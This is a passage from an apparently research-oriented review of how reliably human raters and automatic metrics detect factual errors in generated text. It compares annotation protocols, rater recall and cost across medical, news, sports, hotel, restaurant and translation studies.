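The 78% means that, in the experts' opinion, most of GPT-5's additional finds were real. It is not the share of all errors that the clinicians missed, because the sample contains only disputed sections. Some of the finds were trivial or debatable, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor takes fluid from around the fetus. Others involved claims that could do harm, such as one about how much vaginal bleeding is normal after the test. Cecil and Freedman say their results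 are not an audit of MedExpert under its own rules, because they defined errors more broadly.

The experts also rejected nearly half of the errors that the clinicians had marked in the disputed sample. The clinicians may have been too strict, or the experts may have lacked their specialist knowledge. Adjudicated labels therefore shouldn't all be treated as the truth, nor every difference from them as a missed error.

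Incomplete labels may also partly explain a strange result that Huang and colleagues got with an automatic fact-checker on MedExpert. Their program searched the medical literature for passages about each claim, and GPT-5.4 decided whether those passages refuted it. Its precision works out at about 6% on the full dataset, but it was 56% on a smaller set whose labels five clinicians had double-checked. Precision would rise like this if the original labels missed many errors. But it would also rise if the smaller set had a higher share of faulty claims, so the comparison is only suggestive.

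The fact-checker found 17% of the errors in the full dataset and 26% in the double-checked set, so missing labels don't explain its low recall. Huang and colleagues attribute the low recall to poor evidence and to mistakes in reasoning about it. They also found that larger models and more sources didn't solve the problem.

### News summaries that annotators had passed

A recheck of news article summaries found many unreported errors, even though such summaries should be easier to check than medical answers. The rater has the article and needs to compare only the two texts, whereas the evidence for medical answers is scattered and experts disagree.

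Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, rechecked DeFacto, a dataset in which annotators had explained what was wrong with computer-written summaries. They split these explanations into separate errors, correcting and completing them as they went. They then prompted a language model to suggest further errors, telling it to report too many rather than too few, and reviewed the suggestions themselves. The number of errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, an increase of 31%.

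If the new list is right, the old one contained at most 1,627 of the 2,131 errors (76%). This is a poor measure of what the original annotators could see, because their task was to give feedback for revising the summaries, and one explanation can be enough for that. One annotator wrote that a summary contained unsupported information, "e.g. BDO title, etc.", referring to a darts championship. The summary had also added a player's nationality, which the annotator either didn't notice or included in the "etc."

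The summaries that the original annotators had labelled entirely consistent are better evidence, because any errors in them can't be explained by annotators listing some errors and leaving out the rest. Of 500 such summaries, 128 (about 26%) contained errors.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues also had trouble deciding what was an error. They dropped 181 examples because they couldn't tell whether the model's suggestions were right, and only 284 of the 500 "consistent" summaries kept their label. On 150 examples that two people checked, the annotators agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. They agreed much more than the medical adjudicators did, but dropping the doubtful examples presumably made agreement easier.

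### Ten times as many errors in RAGTruth

Rechecking produced an even larger increase in RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and data-to-text outputs that models wrote from supplied documents or data. Annotators had highlighted stretches of text that the source material did not support. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that when the company Blue Guardrails had two people relabel 408 of the answers and summaries, the number of highlighted stretches rose from 86 to 865.

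A tenfold increase in highlights may overstate how many errors the first annotators missed, because one person may highlight a whole sentence where another marks three phrases in it. The number of faulty outputs is a fairer measure, which Yu and colleagues report in their own recheck of 2,675 outputs. They had a language model look for disagreements with the original labels, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 outputs where it found one. The reviewers found at least one error in 676 outputs where the original annotators had marked nothing. Overall, the number of faulty outputs rose by a factor of 1.68, so the original annotators had caught at most about 60% of them.

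Some of the new errors are easy to overlook:

- A source mentioned 100 sick people, of whom 95 were passengers and 5 were crew. The output had "100 passengers and 5 crew".
- A source named a plaintiff as "Joe Doe", and the output changed this to the more familiar "John Doe".
- A source called a country the easiest place from which to enter another. The output called it a "common route".

The change from Joe to John resembles the one from Noah to Moses in the Moses illusion. But a rater might well notice "common route" and consider it a fair paraphrase. Yu and colleagues counted anything the source doesn't support as an error, even if it is true. They classified 39% of the newly highlighted stretches as unsupported generalizations and 25% as numerical or logical inconsistencies. Raters could have noticed and tolerated many of the generalizations, but they are less likely to have tolerated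 the wrong numbers.

The two reviewers also knew that a model had disagreed with the original label, and they later tested their own error detector on the new labels. They then checked 70 of the outputs they hadn't reviewed, where the model agreed with the original annotators, and found that more than 98% of the labels were right. So the original annotators seem to have missed few errors there, unless the model and the researchers missed the same ones.

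### Crowd workers and experts on the same texts

Unlike the rechecks of DeFacto and RAGTruth, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) compares different kinds of rater. The researchers had language models judge 640 texts from four datasets in the *TRUE* benchmark. Two of the researchers, serving as experts, then reviewed the cases where the models disagreed with the original labels, without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts.

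They concluded that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. These figures don't measure how often annotators missed errors, because they also include consistent sentences that annotators rejected. For example, one original label marked the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a passage that described Hillary Clinton as the 2016 nominee.

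The researchers also hired three crowd workers to judge each of 400 texts. Of the texts that all three judged consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. The French raters may have accepted unsupported information because their instructions mentioned only contradictions, but these workers' instructions stated that unsupported information made a text inconsistent.

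Carelessness probably explains many of these misses. Nahum and colleagues rejected 49% of the crowd's submissions, often because the worker gave no meaningful explanation or pasted in part of the text. Even among the submissions they accepted, agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.07. The workers had little training, and the researchers caution that crowd workers might do much better with more preparation.

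The experts missed errors too. After judging the texts independently, the two experts discussed their disagreements, and 69.3% of the labels that changed went from consistent to inconsistent. In most of these changes, then, one expert had found a problem and the other accepted it after they talked. This suggests that the second expert had missed the problem rather than tolerated it, since someone who had already noticed it and thought it harmless would probably have resisted more. However, people can also give way to a persistent colleague.

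Correcting the labels made most of the language models look better, as expected from the medical results. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. The corrected labels still favour the models to some extent because the experts looked only at disagreements. If a model and the original annotators had missed the same error, the text stayed labelled as correct.

### Rechecks that found fewer misses

At least one audit found few mistakes in annotators' work. *HalDec-Bench* (2025) tests programs that look for errors in image descriptions. The researchers rechecked the labels of 539 sentences against the images and judged 97% of the labels correct.

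Even with that figure, the annotators could have missed a fair number of errors, because most of the correct labels may belong to sentences without an error. If 20% of the sentences contained an error and all the wrong labels were misses, the annotators would have missed 15% of the errors. This would still be far better than the first pass on the medical answers. One likely reason is that the rater compares one sentence with one picture, and doesn't have to search through a long answer or look anything up.

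Long source texts seem to make the work harder. After two rounds of training, 18 annotators for *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. The researchers suspect that the long texts in their dataset made the task particularly difficult. They didn't compare long texts with short ones, and the accuracy figures count both missed errors and false alarms, so this is only weak support for the idea that crowded texts hide errors.

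An LLM judge can also make the opposite mistake and report errors that aren't there. *LEMON* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B to label new outputs in the style of RAGTruth and then inspected a sample. Most of the model's flags were right, and clear misses were rare. Its main fault was flagging too much, especially in data-to-text outputs and list-like answers. The sample had only ten outputs for each combination of model and task.

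*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) offers an explanation for some of these false alarms. In the study, people judged whether 900 answers to general questions were factually correct, and two annotators agreed strongly on the 300 answers they both judged. Automatic labels agreed much less well with a human annotator. Labelling methods that came close to checking an answer's faithfulness to a reference mostly erred by rejecting answers that people considered correct. Some of the "missed" errors in RAGTruth could likewise be true details that the source lacks, although reporting 100 sick passengers on a ship instead of 95 is both factually wrong and unfaithful to the source.

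Rechecking is still far from routine. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) had three annotators label 200 real chatbot conversations, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.591. Only one of the three then labeled another 200. The best of the six language models tested on these labels had a precision of 63%, meaning that 63% of the errors it flagged matched the annotators' labels. The other 37% count as false alarms, but Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may have overlooked errors, so some of those flags may be correct.

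## How the rating task changes what raters catch

Thomson and Reiter's basketball raters found far more of the errors than the annotators of medical answers did, but the texts were too different for this to show how much the task matters. Basketball reports allow a fairer comparison, because several research groups have asked people to look for errors in texts based on RotoWire, a collection of game statistics with reports that people wrote about the games. The results depended heavily on how the groups asked.

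### Counting errors in basketball reports

In 2021, Ratish Puduppully and Mirella Lapata had crowd workers count the supported and contradicted facts in four sentences from each report, a task that Wiseman and colleagues had devised.

In one sentence from such a report, the Warriors pull away at the end by outscoring the Nuggets 42–25 over the final 12 minutes. Reiter, in *A bad way to measure hallucination*, lists three errors in it:

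- The score over those 12 minutes was 25–25.
- The Warriors therefore didn't outscore the Nuggets.
- They didn't pull away either, because they lost the game.

Suppose raters must count the errors in a text that has three, including a wrong score and the word "outscored", and the score is the only wrong number. A rater who checks only the figures will report one error. Another might see all three but report two, because the wrong score and "outscored" seem like the same mistake. A researcher can't tell from the count alone which errors a rater missed and which the rater saw but left out.

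In *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning* (Puduppully, Fu and Lapata, 2022), raters received a cheat sheet for reading the statistics and examples of correct counts. They were told to ignore hallucinations, which presumably means facts that the statistics neither support nor contradict. They earned an average of 35 cents per task, which the researchers say was above the US minimum wage. At the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, 35 cents pays for less than three minutes of checking four sentences against the statistics of two teams.

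Two groups repeated the 2021 study in 2023. Javier González-Corbelle and colleagues used crowd workers. So did Watson and Gkatzia (2023), in *Unveiling NLG Human-Evaluation Reproducibility*, who also gave a small sample to students and colleagues. These are the average numbers of contradicted facts in the human-written reports:

| Study | Raters | Contradicted facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2021 | Crowd workers | 0.07 |
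| González-Corbelle and colleagues | Crowd workers | 0.66 |
| Watson and Gkatzia | Crowd workers | 1.525 |
| Watson and Gkatzia | Students and colleagues | 0.0625 |

*Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) used a much more thorough method and found an average of 1.58 errors in a whole human-written report. From this, Reiter estimates that four sentences should contain about 0.5 errors. He reads the averages in the table as errors per four sentences, so they range from one-eighth of his estimate to three times his estimate.

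However, Watson and Gkatzia's figures add up only if they are averages per sentence. Their crowd workers gave 60 responses on human-written reports (20 reports with three raters each). An average of 1.525 errors per response would give a total of 91.5, which whole-number counts can't produce. Over 240 sentence counts, the same average gives a total of exactly 366. Thomson and colleagues found 63 errors in 556 sentences, or 0.11 per sentence. By that standard, the original crowd's 0.07 was a little low. If González-Corbelle and colleagues also averaged over sentences, the crowds in the replications reported about 6 and 13 times too many errors.

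The figure of 0.0625 is based on too little data to show that academics count better. It represents a single reported error across 16 readings, with two people reading each of eight sentences.

### False alarms in the counts

Watson and Gkatzia's replication also covered computer-written reports from four systems. One fills fixed sentences with values from the statistics, so it should almost never contradict them. The other three are neural networks.

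| Source of the report | Original crowd | Replication crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.07 | 1.53 |
| Templates | 0.08 | 1.36 |
| Puduppully and Lapata's system | 0.27 | 1.53 |
| Rebuffel and colleagues' system | 0.67 | 1.76 |
| Wiseman and colleagues' system | 0.91 | 1.90 |

Workers in the replication reported 1.36 contradictions per sentence in the template reports, and nearly all of these must have been false alarms. The three neural systems ranked in the same order as in the original study, but none of the differences from Puduppully and Lapata's system was significant, whereas two had been originally.

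The replication workers may also have missed real errors. A count of one could mean that a worker found the only error in a sentence, or that the worker overlooked it and objected to a correct fact. The workers recorded only totals, so nobody can check which happened.

Carelessness explains part of the problem. The crowd workers' chance-corrected agreement on contradicted facts was 0.12, compared with 0.42 in the original study. Watson and Gkatzia also discarded 121 responses that failed the original study's attention check. That check rejected anyone who reported more than 20 facts, so a worker who typed small numbers at random would have passed.

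The task was also unclear. Participants complained that they didn't know what counted as a "fact", and many disagreed with the original researchers' view that raters needed no knowledge of the sport. The students and colleagues agreed with each other much more (0.56), but they may still have missed errors. They reported no contradictions in eight sentences from Rebuffel and colleagues' system, whose reports averaged 17 errors each when Thomson and colleagues checked a different sample. The eight sentences may have been unusually accurate, or their errors may have been about things missing from the statistics.

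### A protocol that makes raters mark each error

Thomson and colleagues replaced counting with span annotation, and also changed who did the work and how the researchers checked it.

Thomson and Reiter began by screening raters with a story whose errors they had already marked. The first version of their protocol required raters to find 70% of these errors. Of the 18 crowd workers who took the test, ten made no effort, four fell short and four passed. Three of those who passed took the job. They had also restricted the task to highly rated workers with a US bachelor's degree, because earlier recruits had submitted poor or empty work.

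In the first version, raters earned 8 dollars for a story that took about 25 minutes, or about 20 dollars an hour. A fixed payment per story rewards raters for stopping early, so it helps that Thomson and colleagues later paid a bonus for some stories with more than 40 errors.

Each rater had links to a basketball statistics website and about four pages of instructions. For every error, they highlighted the words, chose one of the six categories described earlier (such as incorrect number or incorrect word), and wrote a correction or an explanation. In the Warriors sentence, a rater would mark "42" as an incorrect number and "outscored" and "pull away" as incorrect words. The categories remind raters to check words as well as figures, and raters have to look up the right score to write the correction.

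Three raters marked each story. In the first version, using five raters instead of three changed the results little and cost much more. A researcher merged the annotations and kept each error that at least two raters had found, even if they had marked it differently.

Finally, four people, including the three original raters, reviewed every highlight on which the raters had not fully agreed. The raters had marked 1,836 possible errors in 90 computer-written stories. All three had marked 1,040 of these identically, and the researchers assumed those were real. At least three of the four reviewers confirmed 759 of the other 796, which left 1,799 errors, or about 20 per story.

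Measured against the final list, the raters did well:

| Errors counted as found | Recall |
|---|---|
| Those that one rater marked | 82% to 87% |
| Those that either of two raters marked | 96% to 98% |
| Those that both of two raters marked | 68% to 74% |
| Those that at least two of three raters marked | 90% |
| Those that all three raters marked | 61% |

Individual raters' precision was between 92% and 98%, so a researcher who can afford two such raters is better off keeping every error that either one marks. Requiring both to agree would raise precision to about 99% but lose more than a quarter of the errors.

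### How far to trust the recall figures

The raters' measured recall is higher than their true recall because the list of errors included only those that at least one of the three raters had found. The researcher also meant to keep only errors that at least two of them had found, so their average recall could hardly fall below two-thirds.

A stricter calculation includes every highlight the reviewers accepted, even if only one rater made it. Based on the published totals, the reviewers accepted about 2,580 different highlights, and each rater made between 66% and 73% of them. This probably underestimates the share of problems each rater caught, because two highlights can describe the same problem.

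The best check on the table's figures comes from 355 wrong names, numbers and words that the researchers planted in 40 human-written reports, partly to keep raters alert in texts with few mistakes. Of these errors, 94% were found by at least two of the three raters. If raters notice errors independently, each must notice about 85% for a majority to catch 94%, because 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 + 0.85³ = 0.94. That is within the table's range of 82% to 87%. However, the planted errors were simple, and raters probably find a smaller share of complicated ones.

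All these raters were crowd workers, so studies that use crowd platforms don't necessarily have low recall. But these workers were a small group who had passed a test and, at least in the first version, regularly watched or played basketball. Thomson and colleagues didn't vary the test, the workers' knowledge, the pay and the highlighting separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the workers' success.

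The protocol also doesn't cover omissions. Thomson and colleagues argue that a 300-word report can't include a thousand data points, so leaving some out is not an accuracy error. That is reasonable for a match report, but raters using this protocol would not have marked an error in the booking confirmation that left out Amsterdam.

### Highlighting errors in hotel descriptions

Asking raters to highlight errors is not enough to make them reliable. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tested this approach on short promotional lines that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. They hired 124 native English speakers with good approval records, ran three pilot studies, and paid a bonus to workers who passed two attention checks. One check claimed that a hotel near a Dubai shopping mall had views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24% of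 the workers passed.

Two workers marked each of 496 lines, and their highlights rarely overlapped. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would be 100% if the two sets of highlights matched exactly. It was about 34% for hotels with long descriptions and 28% for those with short ones. It fell to about 20% and 11% when a match also required both workers to choose the same type of error.

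Many of the highlights were false alarms. The company's specialists checked 60 and found no error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail in a long description marked it as an error, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. If so, long sources can cause false alarms as well as missed errors.

The hotel lines were supposed to be flattering, which made them harder to judge than basketball scores. Raters had to accept "a local gem" but reject a misleading description of the location. The specialists also thought that customers would be unlikely to complain about 13 of the 28 real errors, so a worker who left one of those unmarked may have tolerated it rather than missed it.

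Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective judgements. But they didn't test workers on known errors before hiring them, so stricter selection might have produced better annotations.

### Selecting workers who agree

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tested 200 experienced crowd workers in two stages. First, the workers answered yes/no questions about three summaries, including whether everything in the summary came from the article. Only 26 passed the attention check and differed from the researchers' answers at most once. These workers could then grade 40 more summaries, about an hour's work, and 12 finished.

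The real test covered both invented and missing facts. Workers compared a summary with a reference and graded from 1 to 5 how much of the summary's information was in the reference, and how much of the reference's information was in the summary. The eight selected workers who completed it had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.53, compared with 0.08 among 276 workers who hadn't gone through the selection. Removing unselected workers who had answered too quickly or done very little barely improved agreement.

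But on a sample of 50 questions, the selected workers' grades had almost no correlation with those of experts (0.03). The 95% interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the workers might agree with experts fairly well or not at all, and the result doesn't show that the selection failed. Zhang and colleagues say only that their method doesn't guarantee correct answers.

Passing a test also doesn't guarantee continued effort. One of the 12 workers submitted most of the 40 grades in less time than an average person needs to read the articles. Researchers could look for such lapses by planting known errors throughout the work, as Thomson and colleagues did.

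### Checking one fact at a time

A researcher can make the rating task easier instead of choosing better raters. One way is to split the text into single facts and ask about each one, so that the rater can't check a few and guess the rest.

The final review in Thomson and colleagues' protocol gives an idea of the benefit, because the reviewers saw one highlight at a time. In the published totals, about 1,130 of the original highlights came from only one rater, and the reviewers accepted about 82% of them. Acceptance took three of four votes, so for each accepted highlight, at least one rater who hadn't marked the words must have agreed they were wrong when they were singled out. This suggests that the raters had missed many of these errors rather than tolerated them.

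The 82% overstates the benefit of splitting. Some raters had marked the same problem in different words the first time, and the highlight showed the reviewers where to look and that someone had objected. A fairer test would show raters every factual claim in the text, correct or not, without any hint.

Splitting a text into sentences can also hide errors that depend on context. One story listed a Grizzlies player's points and then said that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. A rater who saw only that sentence would find it true, so the reviewers had a button to show the sentences before and after.

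Questions about the facts in the text don't cover omissions, so raters also need a question about each slot in the record.

### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to interrupt the rater's routine with what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. In studies of AI-assisted decisions, people who had to decide before seeing the AI system's advice were less likely to follow it when it was bad.

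Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tried three versions with 34 employees of a large company. The employees answered eight questions about personnel policy, with a policy document and an AI-written answer to work from. Half of the AI answers were wrong. Each employee had one of these aids for four of the questions:

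- **Write first:** write an answer before seeing the AI's.
- **Read first:** read the document before seeing the AI's answer.
- **Highlighting:** see the passages of the document that most resembled the AI's answer.

Wrong AI answers lowered the quality of the employees' own answers from 5.77 to 4.34, apparently on a scale up to 6. None of the aids significantly reduced this drop, but the study had little chance of detecting an improvement because the employees used only about 18 of the 136 wrong AI answers (13%).

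Some employees kept a wrong statement even when they had the right one. In answer to a question about booking a hotel for a private trip, the AI wrongly approved using a company credit card. One employee copied this statement and added the correct rule, to use a personal card. A rater could do something similar by noticing a contradiction but not deciding which side is right.

The aids also had drawbacks. One employee complained that writing an answer first was more work than editing one, and another found that the highlighting nearly always pointed to the wrong passage. The employees were writing answers rather than rating them, so the study is only indirect evidence about raters. Still, it suggests that researchers should test such an aid before assuming it makes people more careful.

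### Letting a program suggest errors

A program can instead propose errors for the rater to confirm or reject. In 2021, Thomson and Reiter ran a contest for finding errors in basketball stories. Nicolas Garneau and Luc Lamontagne entered a program that highlighted possible errors, and also a combined method in which a person used the highlights to mark the real ones. These are the results on 30 stories, measured against the raters' list:

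| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 50% | 33% |
| Program and person | 84% | 88% |

The person rejected most of the false suggestions and found many errors the program had missed. But the 84% recall was about the same as one of Thomson and colleagues' raters achieved without help. The program seems to have saved effort rather than uncovered more errors, though different people did the work. Thomson and colleagues say the combination can reduce costs substantially but don't give a figure.

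The contest's automatic methods all missed the same 84 of the 622 errors in the test stories, and most of these involved complex statements, such as comparisons between teams. If raters check only the statements a program flags, they will miss such errors too.

Raters can find more flaws when a language model suggests criticisms. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize summaries, and people who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticize computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented some. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

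A rater who trusts the model too much may accept its mistakes. The recheck of medical answers carried this risk, since some experts changed their verdicts after reading comments from GPT-5 and the annotators. Suppose a text has ten errors and a rater finds four. A model then suggests six more, of which three are real. A careful rater accepts only the three real ones, reaching 70% recall and 100% precision. A trusting rater accepts all six and also reaches 70% recall, but with 70% precision, because three of the ten reported errors are false. If a study of assisted rating reports only how many more errors people found, readers can therefore mistake blind trust for better judgement.

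Researchers can reduce the influence of suggestions on raters by having raters mark errors before they see the suggestions. They can also mix in some suggestions they know to be false and count how many the rater accepts.

### What the designs cost

The careful protocol costs less, relative to counting, than one might expect:

| Design | Total cost | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counting (Watson and Gkatzia) | 665 dollars for 400 sentences, three raters each | 1.66 dollars per sentence |
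| Marking errors (Thomson and colleagues) | 30 dollars for a story of about 14 sentences, three raters | About 2.15 dollars per sentence |
| Marking errors (Schmidtová and colleagues) | Almost 800 pounds for 496 hotel lines, two raters each | About 1.60 pounds per line |
| Selecting workers (Zhang and colleagues) | 514 dollars for 12 workers | 43 dollars per worker, before the real task |

The figure for counting includes the responses that Watson and Gkatzia had to collect again. At the 35 cents per task that Puduppully and colleagues paid, three raters would cost only about 26 cents per sentence, before platform fees. The figure for Thomson and colleagues excludes the researcher's time.

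The price of finding an error also depends on how many errors the text contains. A 30-dollar check costs 1.50 dollars per error for the computer-written basketball stories, which have 20 errors each, and 19 dollars per error for the human-written reports, which have 1.58 each. The same careful check therefore becomes more expensive per error as the systems improve.

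## When human scores and automatic metrics disagree

Running an automatic metric alongside a careful human check takes little extra effort, so many researchers have both kinds of score for the same texts. The two often conflict. The raters may have overlooked an omission, or the metric may have given a correct paraphrase a low score, and someone has to read the texts to find out which happened.

### Fluent restaurant descriptions with missing facts

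Dušek and colleagues collected several kinds of judgement on the same outputs in the E2E NLG Challenge, their contest between systems that generate restaurant descriptions. They compared 20 entries and a baseline system called TGen. Crowd workers ranked five outputs at a time for the same record. To rank quality, they saw the record and judged grammar, fluency, adequacy and other factors they thought important. To rank naturalness, they saw only the texts and judged whether a native speaker could have written them. In a separate task, workers marked missing and added information. A slot-matching script also checked for these errors.

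| System | Quality rank | Naturalness rank | Complete outputs (script) | Complete outputs (crowd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slug | 1 | 2–3 | 91% | 74% |
| TUDA | 2–4 | 5–10 | 100% | 74% |
| TGen | 3–6 | 4–8 | 79% | 69% |
| ZHAW2 | 6–8 | 13–17 | 76% | 69% |
| TNT2 | 8–10 | 7–11 | 71% | 62% |
| Sheff1 | 11–14 | 13–17 | 93% | 72% |
| Chen | 20–21 | 2–4 | 11% | 27% |
| Sheff2 | 20–21 | 1 | 5% | 26% |

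A complete output expresses every slot and adds nothing. The ranges show where a system landed in at least 95% of repeated calculations.

Sheff2 came first on naturalness although only 5% of its outputs were complete. The raters judged correctly, because "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One" is natural English, and only someone with the record can see that Clowns is a coffee shop with a customer rating of 3 out of 5. When the workers had the record, they put Sheff2 last. Across all 21 systems, the rank correlation with the share of outputs the script counted as complete is 0.82 for quality and −0.06 for naturalness, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

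Raters who can see the data therefore do penalize missing facts, at least when a system drops them most of the time. Systems that dropped facts less often could still rank well. The script found missing information in 18% of TGen's outputs, 21% of ZHAW2's and 29% of TNT2's, yet all three ranked above Sheff1, which left something out in only 7% of its outputs and had a slot error rate below 1.5%. Dušek and colleagues put all four systems in one broad group whose members don't differ significantly, so their order is uncertain, but completeness evidently did very little for Sheff1's ranking.

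That may not be an error either. The workers gave one verdict on overall quality, and at least one of Sheff1's sentences ended with a stray "is". A worker could have noticed that TNT2 left out a price and still preferred its sentence. Dušek and colleagues chose not to ask about accuracy separately, because the human-written texts in their training data sometimes omit slots too.

Workers also differed in how much they deducted for the same mistake. One gave 82 points to a sentence that called a coffee shop a pub, compared with 100 for the best output in the set. Another gave 20 points to a sentence with the same mistake, though it also left out the customer rating. The contest used only the rankings within each set of five outputs, since each worker had a personal scale.

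Experts can also overlook an omission. One record describes The Vaults as a moderately priced, family-friendly French restaurant in the city centre, near Raja Indian Cuisine. The FORGe3 system wrote "Family-friendly and moderate, The Vaults restaurant is located near Raja Indian Cuisine" and also mentioned the city centre. Dušek and colleagues commented that this output expresses every slot, but the output leaves out that the food is French. The word "Indian" in the neighbour's name may have made the omission harder to notice.

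### The crowd's own counts

The crowd's counts of missing and added facts varied much less between systems than the script's. Workers judged 26% to 74% of a system's outputs complete, compared with 5% to 100% for the script. Careless answers would narrow the range, because they make good systems look worse and bad ones look better. Workers reported added information in 19% of the outputs from TUDA, which fills handwritten templates, while the script found none. If the script was right about Sheff2, the workers passed at least 22% of its faulty outputs. Dušek and colleagues didn't check the workers' answers, and *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* later called these counts unreliable because they overestimated errors.

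In a few cases the crowd may have been more accurate than the script. Workers judged 73% of the outputs from a system called TR2 complete, while the script counted 66% as complete. For FORGe3, the figures were 60% and 41%. For most systems of similar quality, the crowd was stricter than the script. TR2 and FORGe3 both took their templates from human-written texts, and TR2 had by far the most varied phrasing of the template-based entries, so the script may have lacked patterns for some of their wording. Dušek and colleagues attribute FORGe3's low score to noise in its templates, and both explanations could be true.

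BLEU did worse than either. Sheff2 scored 0.54 on BLEU, while FORGe1, a rule-based system, scored only 0.42, although 92% of its outputs were complete. None of the word-overlap metrics correlated above 0.2 with the human judgements of quality or naturalness. When BLEU scores conflict with the factual judgements of raters who can see the record, the raters are more likely to be right.

### Translators and crowd workers on the same scale

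The restaurant contest compares different people doing different tasks, so it can't show whether a bad score came from the rater or from the question. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, separated the two in a study of machine translation. They used 1,418 segments (roughly sentences) translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English, all taken from news texts in the 2020 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). For each language pair, they compared ten translations, some by machines and some by people.

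They collected three new sets of ratings:

- Crowd workers scored each segment from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), with one rating per segment.
- Six professional translators used the same scale, with three ratings per segment.
- Six other professionals highlighted each error and gave it a category and a severity, again with three ratings per segment.

The score is the sum of the penalties for the errors raters marked, so lower scores are better. A major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1 point, and a minor punctuation error 0.1, while a segment too garbled to annotate adds 25. Raters marked at most five errors per segment.

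The crowd and the first group of professionals had the same task, so a difference between them reflects the people. The two groups of professionals had different tasks, so a difference between them mostly reflects the task. These are some of the results for German:

| Translation | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals' error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
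| Human, paraphrased | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku (best machine) | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Online-A (worst machine) | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

Crowd scores ran from 4.85 to 5.31 and professional ones from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide. The two groups almost agreed about the best translation but were 1.53 points apart on the worst. The gap grows with the number of errors, as we would expect if crowd raters miss errors or tolerate them, though we can't tell which from the scores. If the crowd had merely been generous with the scale, it would probably have scored the best translation much higher than the professionals did too.

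A lenient crowd can still put systems in roughly the right order, but does not always. For German, the crowd reversed only 4 of the 45 possible pairs relative to the ranking from expert error marks. For Chinese to English, it reversed 18 of 45, not far from the 22 or 23 expected from random guessing, and ranked one of the two human translations seventh, below several machine translation systems.

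The rating task mattered less for ranking systems. Professionals using the 0-to-6 scale ranked the systems in nearly the same order as those marking errors, with one pair reversed for German. But on single segments, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only about 0.5. Professionals can therefore use a simple scale to rank systems, but not to decide whether a particular text has an error.

The separation isn't perfect, because the crowd gave one rating per segment and the professionals gave three, although this matters little for an average over more than a thousand segments. Freitag and colleagues also didn't have crowd workers mark errors, so we can't tell whether that would have brought the crowd closer to the professionals. Thomson and colleagues' basketball protocol suggests that marking errors can help, but only with workers who first pass a test.

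The crowd also underrated one human translation. Linguists had paraphrased an existing German translation as freely as they could, and the professionals ranked the result third, above every machine. The crowd ranked it fifth, and the original WMT raters ranked it tenth. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. Slot-matching scripts also have trouble with free wording.

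An earlier and much smaller study suggests the same thing. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its Chinese-to-English system had matched human translators, based on ratings from bilingual crowd workers. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, had two professional translators and three bilingual researchers rank the same translations. On texts originally written in Chinese, both groups preferred the human version, but its lead over Microsoft's system was 1.05 points in the professionals' scores and only 0.38 in the researchers'. The professionals also agreed with each other more, though agreement was low in both groups, with a kappa of 0.25 for the professionals and 0.13 for the researchers.

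### Metrics that came closer to the experts

Freitag and colleagues compared automatic metrics with the expert error marks. Most metrics matched the experts' ranking of the machine systems more closely than the contest's original human scores did. The researchers concluded that metrics built on pretrained neural networks can outperform crowd workers.

The comparison with crowd workers strictly applies only to Chinese, because researchers and translators gave the original scores for German. For Chinese, the metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.44 with the expert marks, compared with about 0.29 for the original crowd scores and about 0.14 for the new 0-to-6 crowd scores on the same eight machine systems. For German, the metrics averaged 0.64 and the new crowd scores reached 0.81. With only seven or eight systems per language pair, reversing the order of one or two pairs of systems changes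 these figures a good deal. The results show that metrics can beat cheap human ratings, but they don't establish how often this happens.

The experts rated human translations clearly above machine translations, but the metrics did not. When Freitag and colleagues added the human translations to the comparison, the metrics' average correlation with the experts fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese. On single segments, the correlation was below 0.3 even without human translations. In 2020, a researcher could have trusted a typical metric to compare two machine systems, but not to determine whether one sentence was right.

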